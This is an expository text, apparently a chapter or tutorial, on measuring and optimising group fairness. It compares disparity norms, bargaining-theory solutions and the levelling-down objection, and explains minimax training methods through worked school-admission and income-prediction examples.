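A two-sided disparity, |sᵢ − b|, counts both over- and under-representation, while a one-sided shortfall, max(0, b − sᵢ), counts only under-representation. Suppose a small district supplies 50 of a school's 1,000 applicants and receives 25 of the 200 places. The district's selection rate is 50%, and the rate for the other 950 applicants is about 18.4%. Measured against the overall rate of 20%, the largest two-sided disparity is 30 points and the largest shortfall is 1.6 points.

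The two can differ this much because the small district's surplus lowers each larger group's rate only slightly. If groups do not overlap and none falls more than D below the overall rate, a group that makes up a fraction p of the applicants can exceed the overall rate by as much as D(1 − p)/p. For a group of 5%, that is 19 times D. Someone who objects to privilege will want the two-sided measure, but someone concerned about deprivation may see little reason to take 15 places from the small district to raise everyone else's rate by 1.6 points. The two-sided score would also fall if the school abolished those 15 places, although nobody would gain.

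The four-fifths rule does not measure surpluses directly, but it penalises them indirectly because it divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The small district's 50% rate lowers the ratio for everyone else, whose rate is 18.4%, to 18.4/50 = 0.37. Their ratio to the overall rate of 20% would be 0.92.

A one-sided measure is safe only if every group that could lose has its own entry in the disparity vector. In the Paris school that overshot its target for low-income pupils, the other pupils are 43 points short. A vector like Gale and Marian's has no entry for them, so a one-sided norm would give this school a perfect score.

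### Four ways to compare losses

Selection rates show who gets a place, but not how well a prediction model works for each group. For that, researchers compare losses, and there are several ways to do so. Suppose a model predicts income from one feature, such as age, and must use the same slope θ for groups A and B. Income and the feature are both expressed as distances from their averages, which are the same in both groups, and the feature has a variance of 1. The best slope is 1 for A and 3 for B. Even with those slopes, average squared errors of 4 and 6 remain, because age does not determine income. The losses are:

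R_A = 4 + (θ − 1)²

R_B = 6 + (θ − 3)²

The baseline ignores the feature and predicts the average income for everyone, so θ = 0 and the losses are 5 and 15. The most that A can gain over the baseline is 5 − 4 = 1, and the most that B can gain is 15 − 6 = 9. Each rule below leads to a different slope:

| Rule | Slope | Losses (A, B) | Improvements (A, B) | Regrets (A, B) | Relative improvements (A, B) |
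|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the largest loss | 2.5 | 6.25, 6.25 | −1.25, 8.75 | 2.25, 0.25 | −125%, 97% |
| Maximise the smallest improvement | 1 | 4, 10 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 | 100%, 56% |
| Minimise the largest regret | 2 | 5, 7 | 0, 8 | 1, 1 | 0%, 89% |
| Maximise the smallest relative improvement | 1.5 | 4.25, 8.25 | 0.75, 6.75 | 0.25, 2.25 | 75%, 75% |

Minimising the largest loss favours B, whose incomes are harder to predict, and leaves A worse off than if the model had ignored age. Maximising the smallest improvement favours A, because A can gain at most 1, so its improvement is always the smaller one near the optimum. Regret is how much worse a group does than under its own best model. Minimising the largest regret sets the slope halfway between the groups' best slopes of 1 and 3, which removes all of A's gain but only a ninth of B's.

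Relative improvement is a group's gain divided by the most it could gain. One minus this ratio equals the group's regret divided by the most it could gain, so maximising the smallest relative improvement is the same as minimising a weighted max-norm of the regrets, with larger weights for groups that have less to gain.

### Groups as bargainers

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) propose relative improvement and connect all four rules to bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties with conflicting interests might divide the gains from an agreement. The groups are the players, and each group's utility is its loss with the sign reversed. If the groups cannot agree on a model, they fall back on the baseline, called the disagreement point. The ideal point gives every group the result it would get from its own best model, which is usually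 impossible for all groups at once.

Each rule then matches a known solution. Minimising the largest loss gives the Rawlsian solution, which maximises the lowest utility. Maximising the smallest improvement gives the egalitarian solution, in which gains are measured from the disagreement point. Minimising the largest regret gives the equal-loss solution, in which distances are measured from the ideal point. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, published in 1975, which for two players gives both the same fraction of their possible gain.

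The equal-loss solution uses the max-norm directly. It belongs to a family that Yu proposed in 1973, which minimises the Lp norm of the regrets:

(Σᵢ |Rᵢ(f) − Rᵢ(fᵢ*)|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the same as minimising the sum of the groups' losses, because each group's best possible loss is fixed. With p = ∞, it minimises the largest regret.

Bargaining theory usually assumes that the players can reach any mixture of two feasible outcomes. The school in the first example needed lotteries for this. Prediction models often don't need them, because two models can be averaged into one. If the loss is convex, as squared error is for linear models, the averaged model is at least as good for every group as a random choice between the two. Han, Banerjee and Sun use this to prove that each efficient outcome can be reached by a single model. They leave open what happens in models with more parameters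 than the data can determine, including many neural networks.

### What each solution guarantees

Bargaining theorists compare solutions by axioms, which are properties that a fair agreement might be expected to have:

- Pareto optimality means that no other model would help one group without hurting another. The weak version rules out only models that every group would prefer.
- Symmetry means that swapping the groups' labels swaps their results and changes nothing else.
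- Scale invariance means that multiplying one group's losses by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not affect the groups' relative improvements.
- Translation invariance covers only the adding of constants.
- Individual monotonicity means that if a wider choice of models improves one group's best possible result and leaves the other's unchanged, the first group does not end up worse off.
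- Strong monotonicity means that a wider choice of models never makes any group worse off.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing models that were not chosen does not change the choice.

All the solutions satisfy symmetry. The table gives the main differences for two groups, and includes the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the groups' improvements.

| What is compared | Solution | Pareto optimality | Scale invariance | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
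|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Rawlsian | Weak | No | Yes | Yes |
| Improvement | Egalitarian | Weak | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regret | Equal-loss | Weak | No | Yes | Only if best results are unchanged |
| Relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Full | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product of improvements | Nash | Full | Yes | No | No |

The monotonicity results for loss and improvement assume that the rule equalises the groups, which the smallest-improvement rule does not do in the example above. Weak and full Pareto optimality are equivalent when the loss is strictly convex, as in ordinary linear regression.

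Han, Banerjee and Sun's claim that regret lacks individual monotonicity does not follow from their definition when there are two groups. Suppose a wider choice of models improved group A's best possible result, left group B's unchanged and still made A worse off. A's regret would rise, and because the rule equalises regrets, B's would rise too. Both groups would then be better off under the old model. That model is still available and has a smaller largest regret, so the rule would not have replaced it.

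Every solution in the table except the Rawlsian one satisfies translation invariance. If A's unavoidable error rose from 4 to 6 in the worked example, minimising the largest loss would move the slope from 2.5 to 2, while the other slopes would not change. The Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but relative improvement does not, because removing an unchosen model can lower a group's best possible result and so change the fraction of its possible gain that it has achieved. In the example, the Nash slope is about 1.27, which gives A 93% of its possible gain and B 67%.

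For two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies full Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that no solution satisfies all four for three or more groups. Han, Banerjee and Sun therefore use leximin, which breaks ties in the smallest relative improvement by comparing the second smallest, then the third, and so on. They also weaken individual monotonicity so that it applies only when adding options leaves the results available to all the other groups unchanged.

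Maximizing the smallest relative improvement also guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models. Choosing the baseline would give every group a relative improvement of zero, so the maximum cannot be negative. The same argument works for absolute improvement, but not for regret or loss.

### Income prediction in North Dakota

Han, Banerjee and Sun tested the rules on the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US household survey. They used linear models to predict the logarithm of full-time workers' income, with the average as the baseline. One test divided North Dakota workers into white and non-white and used age as the only feature. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their achievable improvement and white workers −74%, which means the predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline.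 Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57%.

The cause is a difference in how much age reveals about income. Equal regrets mean that 174% of white workers' achievable improvement equals 18% of non-white workers', so the second quantity must be about 9.7 times the first. Taking white workers' achievable improvement as one unit gives:

| | White workers | Non-white workers |
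|---|---|---|
| Achievable improvement | 1 | 9.7 |
| Improvement under minimax regret | −0.74 | 7.9 |
| Regret under minimax regret | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Improvement under relative improvement | 0.57 | 5.5 |
| Regret under relative improvement | 0.43 | 4.2 |

White workers can lose more than their entire possible gain before their regret matches that from a modest loss for non-white workers. Equalising absolute improvements would have the opposite problem. Because white workers can gain at most one unit, non-white workers would get only about a tenth of their possible gain.

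North Dakota is an extreme case. The problem is real but much milder in many places, and a model with only one feature exaggerates it. Across 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping by race or sex, the ratio between the two groups' achievable improvements ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80, and was below 0.5 or above 2 in 26% of cases. Adding education, marital status and householder status to age raised North Dakota's ratio for race from 0.10 to 0.32, and California's was close to 1, at 1.14.

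In the table, switching from minimax regret to relative improvement raises accuracy by 1.3 units for white workers and lowers it by 2.4 for non-white workers. Han, Banerjee and Sun regard equal fractions as fair because a unit of loss may not mean the same thing for groups that differ in predictability. This argument is persuasive if the units are arbitrary. But if the loss is the number of missed cancers per thousand patients, a unit means the same thing in every group, and a scale-invariant measure discards that information.

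### Where relative improvement can mislead

The result depends on the baseline. If groups A and B in the worked example already had a model with a slope of 0.5, and the analyst used it as the baseline, the chosen slope would fall from 1.5 to about 1.33. A's loss would drop from 4.25 to 4.11 and B's would rise from 8.25 to 8.78. The existing model already suits A fairly well, so A has less left to gain, and each further unit of improvement for A counts for more. Han, Banerjee and Sun accept that a new baseline defines a new bargaining problem. They recommend fixing a simple default in advance, such as the average, and advise against using a model that is already a compromise between the groups.

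The method also needs an estimate of each group's best achievable loss. Errors in that estimate matter most when the achievable improvement is small, because the method divides by that improvement. Han, Banerjee and Sun prove a finite-sample error bound that is inversely proportional to the smallest achievable improvement of any group. If a group's achievable improvement is zero, its relative improvement is undefined.

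A group can also have a high relative improvement and still have a poor result. Suppose a diagnostic model has a baseline error rate of 40% in two groups of patients. The best available model would cut it to 38% in the first group and 5% in the second. A model that achieves 75% of the possible improvement in both groups has error rates of 38.5% and 13.75%. The groups are equal in relative improvement and the first group has lower regret, but more than a third of the first group's diagnoses are wrong.

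Comparing losses would put the first group at the top of the list, though no available model could cut its error rate by more than half a point. It probably needs better data. If its medical records are thin because clinics have neglected it, its best achievable result looks worse, so the model's performance looks closer to the best possible. An analyst who reports relative improvement should therefore also report each group's loss.

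Relative improvement has another problem when the number of places is fixed, because a group's best possible result then depends on its size. With 200 places, the school could admit every applicant from West or South, but at most two-thirds of East's 300 applicants and half of North's 400. If the baseline is no places, equal relative improvement gives selection rates of about 29% in West and South, 19% in East and 14% in North. Applicants from North would have half the chance of those from West only because more people from North had applied.

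## Can shrinking the largest gap make everyone worse off?

Shrinking the largest gap can make everyone worse off because a disparity measures only how a group fares relative to a benchmark. If the benchmark is the average outcome, an allocation can remove every disparity by giving all groups the same poor result.

Suppose an agency can choose among three allocations for three groups of equal size, with benefits on a scale from 0 to 1:

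| Allocation | Benefit to each group | Average | Largest distance from the average | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The max-norm of the disparities ties B and C and ranks both above A, although every group does worse under C than under A. Maximin compares the lowest benefits, so it ranks C last and ties A and B. Leximin breaks that tie by sorting each allocation's benefits from lowest to highest, (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) for A and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for B, and comparing them position by position. The lowest entries are equal and A's second entry is higher, so leximin ranks A first.

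Using the max-norm as a penalty on average benefit solves only part of the problem. B then always beats C, but B also beats A once the weight λ exceeds about 0.71. If B were unavailable, C would beat A once λ exceeded about 0.93.

Counting only shortfalls from the average doesn't help either, because making the better-off groups worse off also lowers the average. Counting only shortfalls from a fixed target does help. With a target of 0.7, the largest shortfalls are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.25 for C, the same ranking as under maximin.

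### The levelling-down objection

Moving from A to B is levelling down, since it closes the gaps by making two groups worse off without helping the third. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) uses levelling down to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, removing inequality must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would therefore be in one way better, because it would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people, even though blind people would gain nothing. Parfit suggests that many people will find this impossible to believe.

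Most egalitarians also care how well off people are. Parfit calls them pluralists, and they can say that the blinding would make things much worse overall. The penalty form expresses this kind of view, with λ as the weight on equality. Parfit points out that pluralists have no principled way to set that weight. They may find it hard to say whether everyone at 150 is better than half the people at 200 and half at a lower level, for any lower level between 120 and 150.

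In a later defence of giving priority to the worse off, Parfit (2012) argues that the pluralist answer still doesn't meet the objection. He holds that a moral theory should be right about which facts can make an outcome better, and also about which outcome is better overall. Pluralists still have to say that the blinding is good in some way, which Parfit denies.

### Levelling down in machine learning

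Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down in practice. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If false alarms become too frequent before the gap closes, the developers can close the rest of it by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patient.

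Software that maximises accuracy under a parity requirement tends to take this step automatically, because changing borderline decisions costs the least accuracy. Suppose a system flags patients whose risk exceeds 50%, and the share flagged is 20 percentage points lower in one group of 1,000 patients than in another. Near the cut-off, each group has ten patients at every percentage point of risk. The software could close the gap in two ways:

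| | Raise the lower group only | Move each group halfway |
|---|---|---|
| New cut-off in the lower group | 30% | 40% |
| New cut-off in the higher group | 50% | 60% |
| Extra cancers found in the lower group | 80 | 45 |
| Extra cancers missed in the higher group | 0 | 55 |
| Net increase in errors | 40 | 20 |

Moving each group halfway adds only half as many errors. A method that maximises accuracy will therefore select it, even though it finds 90 fewer cancers, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that disadvantaging the better-served group and advantaging the other is optimal when a classifier's risk estimates are accurate.

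Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether real tools behave this way by running Fairlearn's introductory example on a dataset about adults' incomes. They let the model grow complex enough to treat men and women differently, and enforced three kinds of parity in turn. Each time, the gap narrowed because one sex's rate rose and the other's fell. Code from AI Fairness 360 produced the same pattern.

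These runs alone do not establish levelling down, because the group that started behind gained, and the other group's loss may have been necessary for that gain. To test this, Mittelstadt and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs for men and women separately. They could raise women's rate of positive decisions to the level that demographic parity had produced without lowering men's rate, so men's loss had only made the two rates equal. This is good evidence about how the methods work but not about harm, because a positive decision here is only a prediction that someone has a high income.

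Zietlow and colleagues' results on image classifiers are closer to allocation C. Most of the fairness methods they tested narrowed the gap in recall (the share of true cases a model finds) by reducing average recall for every group. A developer who reported only the gap would present this as a success, so reports should also give each group's recall.

### Can equality be worth the loss?

The levelling-down objection assumes that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection by rejecting this assumption. If a murderer escapes detection and lives happily, many people would think this bad even if punishing him would benefit nobody. Fairness between groups might matter in the same way. This makes it coherent to say that B is better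 than A in one respect, but it does not show that B is better overall, and few egalitarians would claim that it is.

Other egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from unjust treatment. As Parfit notes, they can hold that there is reason to remove it only when doing so benefits the worse off. This view avoids the levelling-down objection, but it may give them little basis for objecting to inequalities that nobody caused.

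Equality can also be valuable for its effects, but these depend heavily on context, as two American cases discussed by Mittelstadt and colleagues show. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Benton County, Oregon, faced a lawsuit against its plan to let same-sex couples marry, and stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's law was settled. Both decisions levelled down and left a disparity vector of (0, 0), so every norm gives both the same value, zero. Yet Jackson withdrew a benefit to avoid sharing it, while Benton County acted temporarily and in support of the excluded couples.

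### When the number of places is fixed

The objection also has a practical reply. If a school has 200 places and fills them all, any place that North loses goes to a pupil from another district. The overall selection rate stays at 20%, so one district's rate can fall only if another's rises. The school could not move from an allocation like A to one like C.

The reply fails when the supply is not fixed. A diagnostic model can flag any number of patients, and a lender can reject more applicants from every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that classifiers typically have no information about "how big the pie is". The reply also fails if an institution can leave places empty or close a programme, as Jackson did with its pools.

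Shrinking the largest gap can make every group worse off even when every place is filled, if the benefit depends on who receives a place. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments, and two groups of patients each include 60 ill people. One rule gives appointments to 55 ill people in the first group, 35 in the second and 10 healthy people. Another gives them to 30 ill people in each group and 40 healthy people. The second rule removes the gap in treatment rates and fills every appointment, but it treats fewer ill people in each group.

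Where the reply holds, the groups cannot all lose, but the worst-off group still can. Suppose three districts of equal size have selection rates of 50%, 25% and 15%. The overall rate is 30%, and the largest disparity is the first district's surplus of 20 points. If the rates change to 43%, 33% and 14%, the largest disparity falls to 16 points, even though the third district, which already had the lowest rate, loses places.

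### Rules that avoid needless losses

Maximin gives no credit for closing a gap, but it still permits needless losses, as the tie between A and B shows. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add a requirement that rules them out. The chosen classifier must be Pareto optimal, so no other classifier may dominate it by lowering one group's risk, or average loss, without raising any other's. With P, the Pareto front, as the set of such classifiers and r(h) as the vector of group risks under classifier h, they solve:

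minimise ‖r(h)‖∞ over all h in P

The max-norm here is taken over losses, not disparities. In the example, A dominates both B and C, which leaves only A.

Martinez and colleagues also prove that a classifier with equal risks is no better for any group than their minimax Pareto classifier. Suppose the equal-risk classifier gives every group a risk of e. The minimax Pareto classifier minimizes the largest group risk, so none of its group risks can exceed e. A policymaker who insists on equality can still start from the minimax Pareto classifier and worsen its results for the better-served groups, which makes levelling down a deliberate decision instead of a side effect of training.

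For two groups, the classifier on the Pareto front with the smallest gap also has the lowest worst-group risk. With three or more groups, these can be different classifiers. If the risks change from (0.10, 0.30, 0.25) to (0.18, 0.32, 0.20), the gap between the highest and lowest falls from 0.20 to 0.14, but the worst-off group's risk rises from 0.30 to 0.32. Both classifiers could be on the Pareto front, because the third group's risk falls.

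Leximin also avoids needless losses, and it settles more ties. Suppose a fourth allocation, D, gives the groups 1.0, 0.55 and 0.5. Neither A nor D dominates the other, and both have a lowest benefit of 0.5, so minimax Pareto fairness allows either. Leximin picks A because A's second-lowest benefit is 0.6, while D's is 0.55. But no formula can express leximin as a single score when benefits vary continuously, so an analyst cannot simply use it as a penalty.

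A floor is easier to use. It sets a minimum level t for every group and maximises total benefit among the allocations that respect it:

maximise B(f) subject to minᵢ uᵢ(f) ≥ t

A and B both meet a floor of 0.5, and A has the higher total. At the school, a floor of 15% on selection rates would guarantee West 15 places instead of 6, leaving nine fewer for the other districts.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call such floors "minimum rate constraints" and tested them on the income data. As they raised the floor on selection rates, the disadvantaged group's rate rose alone until it reached the other group's, and then both rose together. Under demographic parity, the advantaged group's rate kept falling. For the same remaining gap, the floor typically reduced accuracy more than demographic parity did. Using a floor also requires deciding what minimum is acceptable, which Mittelstadt and colleagues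 consider an advantage because it forces a discussion of harm.

Sometimes there isn't enough for everyone to reach the floor. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives an example in which ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but if eight people get five units each, those eight survive. When the outcome is survival, maximin ranks these options equally because the worst-off person dies either way, while leximin ranks saving eight people higher. Assigning the eight shares by lottery would also give everyone the same 80% chance of survival.

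### How much priority should the worst-off group have?

Rules that protect the worst-off group from needless losses can still impose large losses on other groups to give it a small gain. Suppose the agency could also choose E, which gives every group 0.501. Maximin, minimax Pareto fairness and leximin all rank E above A. The third group gains 0.001, while the first loses 0.399 and the second loses 0.099.

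John Rawls gave the best-known defence of such priority. His difference principle allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged. In *A Theory of Justice*, he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position, talents or interests. He argues that they would judge each possible society by its worst position, because any of them might end up in it.

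This makes the principle look like extreme caution about risk, but Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that the maximin criterion for distribution and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". His later case for the principle appeals to reciprocity, the idea that social arrangements should benefit everyone. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that this benefit is measured against an equal division of income and wealth. The existing distribution would be a poor benchmark because past injustices have given some people more bargaining power than others.

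Reciprocity gives the third group a reason to object to A when the equal division E is available, because A would leave that group slightly below its equal share so that the others could have more. But it is less clear why a complaint about 0.001 should outweigh a loss of 0.399.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines an extremely expensive treatment that would very slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe cognitive disability. Society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. The difference principle would require the treatment no matter how many people lost their education or how much they wanted it, as long as nobody else ended up worse off than the person it helps.

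In another of Harsanyi's cases, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle would treat the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. His conclusion holds only if the outcome is measured over each patient's whole life, because the cancer patient is then worse off whoever gets the drug. If the outcome is how much longer each patient lives, whoever goes untreated has almost no time left, so leximin would treat the patient with decades to gain. The example of the expensive treatment doesn't have this weakness.

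Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of society and not for how a doctor treats patients or a university treats its students. Citing Rawls in support of maximin for a clinic or a school therefore goes beyond what he claimed. Harsanyi found the reply inept, because a health service must also decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most ill. However, he accepted maximin as a practical approximation, for example in designing income taxes, because it needs less detailed comparison of what different people gain.

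Prioritarianism lies between maximin and Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which counts equal gains equally. Parfit defines prioritarianism as the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This priority has limits, so a large enough gain to the better off can outweigh a small gain to the worse off.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, write a version for two groups:

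maximise k × (benefit to the worst-off group) + (benefit to the better-off group), with k > 1

Maximin is the extreme case in which k is infinite. Adding a third group with a weight of 1 gives A a score of 0.5k + 1.5 and E a score of 0.501k + 1.002. E scores higher only if k exceeds 498, so someone who counts the worst-off group's benefits ten times as heavily as the other groups' would still choose A. A also scores higher than B for every finite k, because a loss that helps nobody always lowers the score.

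Parfit's own version differs slightly because the weight depends on a person's absolute level, not on a comparison with others. He compares this to breathing at high altitude, which is just as hard if nobody else is lower down. Adding up the square roots of the benefits has this property, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 2.4 times as much to the total as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

Prioritarianism handles E better than maximin does, and it explains concern for the worst-off group without treating a needless loss as good in any way. But it does not determine how large k should be. Parfit acknowledges that people must use their judgement, so prioritarians have the same difficulty choosing k as pluralist egalitarians have choosing λ.

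### A group average is not a person

All of these arguments are harder to apply when the figures are group averages. Suppose the first group's 0.9 under A comes from nine people with a benefit of 1 and one person with 0, while everyone in the third group has 0.5. The worst-off person then belongs to the best-off group. A rule that gives priority to the third group would not help that person, and might take resources from their group. Equal averages can be just as misleading, because two groups can both average 0.5 when half the people in each have a benefit of 1 and the other half have 0.

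Hertweck and colleagues point out that theories of distributive justice usually concern individuals, while standard fairness metrics compare groups. Rawls's difference principle is a partial exception because it compares the prospects of representative members of social classes. Hertweck and colleagues propose two separate checks: how far the distribution among individuals departs from the chosen ideal, and whether those departures fall more heavily on some groups. On this account, a gap between groups is a sign of structural injustice, but individuals may still be treated unjustly when there is no gap.

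Comparing individuals instead of groups would not settle how to fill the school's places, though. If an admitted pupil counts as 1 and a rejected pupil as 0, every way of filling the 200 places produces 200 ones and 800 zeros, so all of these ways tie under both maximin and leximin. The school has to compare something else, such as each pupil's chance of admission or how advantaged the pupil already is.

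Selection rates by district can be a poor proxy for those facts. Under admission by scores alone, 304 of the 800 rejected pupils come from North and only 94 from West, even though West has by far the lowest selection rate. If the school gives more places to West and fills them by test score, they will go to West's highest scorers, who may come from its wealthiest families. A poor pupil from North could lose a place to one of them. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. To detect this at the school, officials would need to compare pupils within each district, for example by family income, as well as comparing district averages.

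## How is a worst-case objective optimised?

A school with four candidate allocations can calculate the largest disparity under each and pick the allocation where it is smallest. When there are too many candidates to list, as with the possible settings of a prediction model, a computer has to search by making small improvements, and minimising a maximum makes that search harder.

### Why the maximum is awkward

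Most prediction models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the objective changes with each model parameter and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it. Every group influences the step if the objective is an average, but only the worst group does if it is a maximum. Where two groups tie for worst, the maximum has a kink, at which the direction of improvement changes abruptly.

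In the earlier income example, groups A and B share one slope θ, and their losses are R_A = 4 + (θ − 1)² and R_B = 6 + (θ − 3)². B has the larger loss when θ is below 2.5 and A has the larger loss when θ is above it, so the largest loss is lowest at the kink, θ = 2.5. Starting from 2.40 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the larger loss goes to 2.52, then 2.22, then 2.37, and keeps moving between about 2.2 and 2.6. The steps do not shrink near the optimum because the gradient, or rate of change, at θ = 2.5 is 3 for A and −1 for B, whereas the gradient of a smooth objective would fall to zero at its optimum.

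The weighted average of the two gradients is zero if A has a weight of 1/4 and B a weight of 3/4, so minimising R_A/4 + 3R_B/4 gives θ = 2.5. If we knew these weights in advance, we could minimise this weighted average instead of solving the worst-case problem. Most of the methods below search for the weights and the model together. Another option is to smooth the kink with a high p-norm, which changes the objective slightly.

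### The linear program and its weights

When disparities are simple functions of the allocation, there is no need for gradient descent. The standard reformulation adds one variable, t, as a ceiling on every disparity:

minimise t subject to −t ≤ dᵢ ≤ t for every group i

The lowest feasible t is the smallest achievable max-norm. Selection rates are linear in the number of places each group receives, so the problem is a linear program if the other constraints are also linear. Standard software solves such programs quickly, even with thousands of groups.

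Suppose the school with district disparities of +4, +2, −4 and −14 points is willing to reassign at most 13 places. The lowest possible t is then 3. West needs 11 more places and South needs two more to reach a selection rate of 17%. North and East give up these 13 places between them, with at least four coming from North.

Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem that assigns each constraint a value measuring how much the optimum would improve per unit of loosening. Here the values on the groups' limits act as group weights. They are nonnegative and sum to one, and a group can have a positive weight only if its disparity is at the maximum. They sum to one because loosening every group's limit by one point would lower t by one point. At the school, West's weight is 1/3, South's is 2/3, and the other two districts' weights are zero. Lowering t by another point would require one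 more place for West and two more for South, so one extra place would lower it by a third of a point.

The weights also give a proof that no allocation gets t below 3. The weighted shortfall starts at 14/3 + 8/3 = 22/3 points. A place given to West cuts West's shortfall by one point, and a place given to South cuts South's by half a point, so either lowers the weighted shortfall by 1/3. Thirteen places lower it to 3 at best. The larger of the two shortfalls can't be below their weighted average, so t can't be below 3.

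In the penalty form, maximise B(f) − λt, the weights sum to λ instead of one.

When each entry dᵢ is the difference between a group's error rate Rᵢ and a fixed benchmark, the upper limit, dᵢ ≤ t, pushes the model to reduce errors in badly served groups. The lower limit, −t ≤ dᵢ, pushes it towards levelling down, i.e. *increasing* errors in well-served groups. Minimax drops the lower limit and keeps only an upper limit on the error rate itself, Rᵢ ≤ t.

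Minimax can also use standard training software, because it needs only non-negative weights on the groups. Diana and colleagues point out that methods for equalising error rates generally need negative weights on some groups. Squared error is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a computer can find its minimum reliably, but if one group's error has a negative weight, the weighted total may no longer be convex.

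### A game between a learner and an adversary

A model's losses are rarely linear in its settings, but the idea of group weights still works. The largest of several losses equals the highest weighted average anyone could form from them, because the highest average puts all the weight on the worst group. The minimax problem is therefore the same as:

minimise over θ the maximum over q of Σᵢ qᵢRᵢ(θ)

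where the weights qᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. This describes a game in which a learner chooses the model and an adversary chooses the weights. In the method of Diana and colleagues, who call the adversary a regulator, each round has two steps. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted loss. The adversary then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size. Rescaling the weights so that they sum to one makes them easier to read. With three groups, equal starting weights and η = 1, one update looks like this:

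| Loss | Old weight | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.49 | 0.39 |

The worst group's weight rises but the other groups keep most of theirs, so the next model does not shift abruptly towards a single group. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would be about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. In practice the learner adjusts to the new weights, so the third group's loss should fall before then.

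The final result is a random choice among the models from all the rounds, each equally likely. Using only the last model could be a mistake, because the right weights do not always identify the right solution. At the school, if a surplus counts as a negative shortfall, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make every split of the 13 places between West and South equally good. One of those splits gives all 13 to South and leaves West 14 points short.

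For losses between 0 and 1, Diana and colleagues prove that after ln K/(2ε²) rounds with K groups, the largest expected group loss is within ε of the lowest possible. With ε = 0.05, that is about 277 rounds for four groups and 921 for a hundred, so the number of rounds grows slowly as groups are added. But each round requires training a complete model, and the proof assumes that the learner finds the exact optimum every time. That assumption is realistic for linear regression but not for minimising the number of classification mistakes, where the method is only a heuristic.

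In the capped version, the adversary raises a group's weight when the group's loss exceeds the cap γ and lowers it, but never below zero, when the loss is under the cap. The guarantee is much weaker. With ε = 0.05 and four groups, the formula gives more than 16 million rounds.

The capped version is still the useful one when the loss is a false positive rate, because a useless model that always predicts "no" has no false positives in any group and so solves the pure minimax problem.

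Their experiments, from 2020 and 2021, used small public datasets. In one, linear regression predicted violent crime rates in 1,594 American communities, grouped by race. The largest group error fell to just under 0.02, with three groups nearly tied at that level and white communities at a slightly lower error. Such ties are normal because, if one group alone had the largest loss, a small change in the model could usually reduce it by raising the loss of a group with a lower one.

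In another experiment, models predicted reoffending from Florida arrest records. The minimax model's largest group error was about 0.325, and its lowest was 0.295. A method that equalised errors gave every group an error between 0.38 and 0.39, which was worse for all of them. These are errors on the training data, so they show how well the methods optimise but don't measure how well the models would predict new cases.

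### Sampling from the worst-off group

Training a complete model in every round is expensive. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, replace it with a single small step:

1. Measure every group's loss on a fixed comparison set.
2. Draw one new example from the group with the highest loss.
3. Take one gradient step using that example, and repeat.
4. At the end, return the average of the model's settings over all steps.

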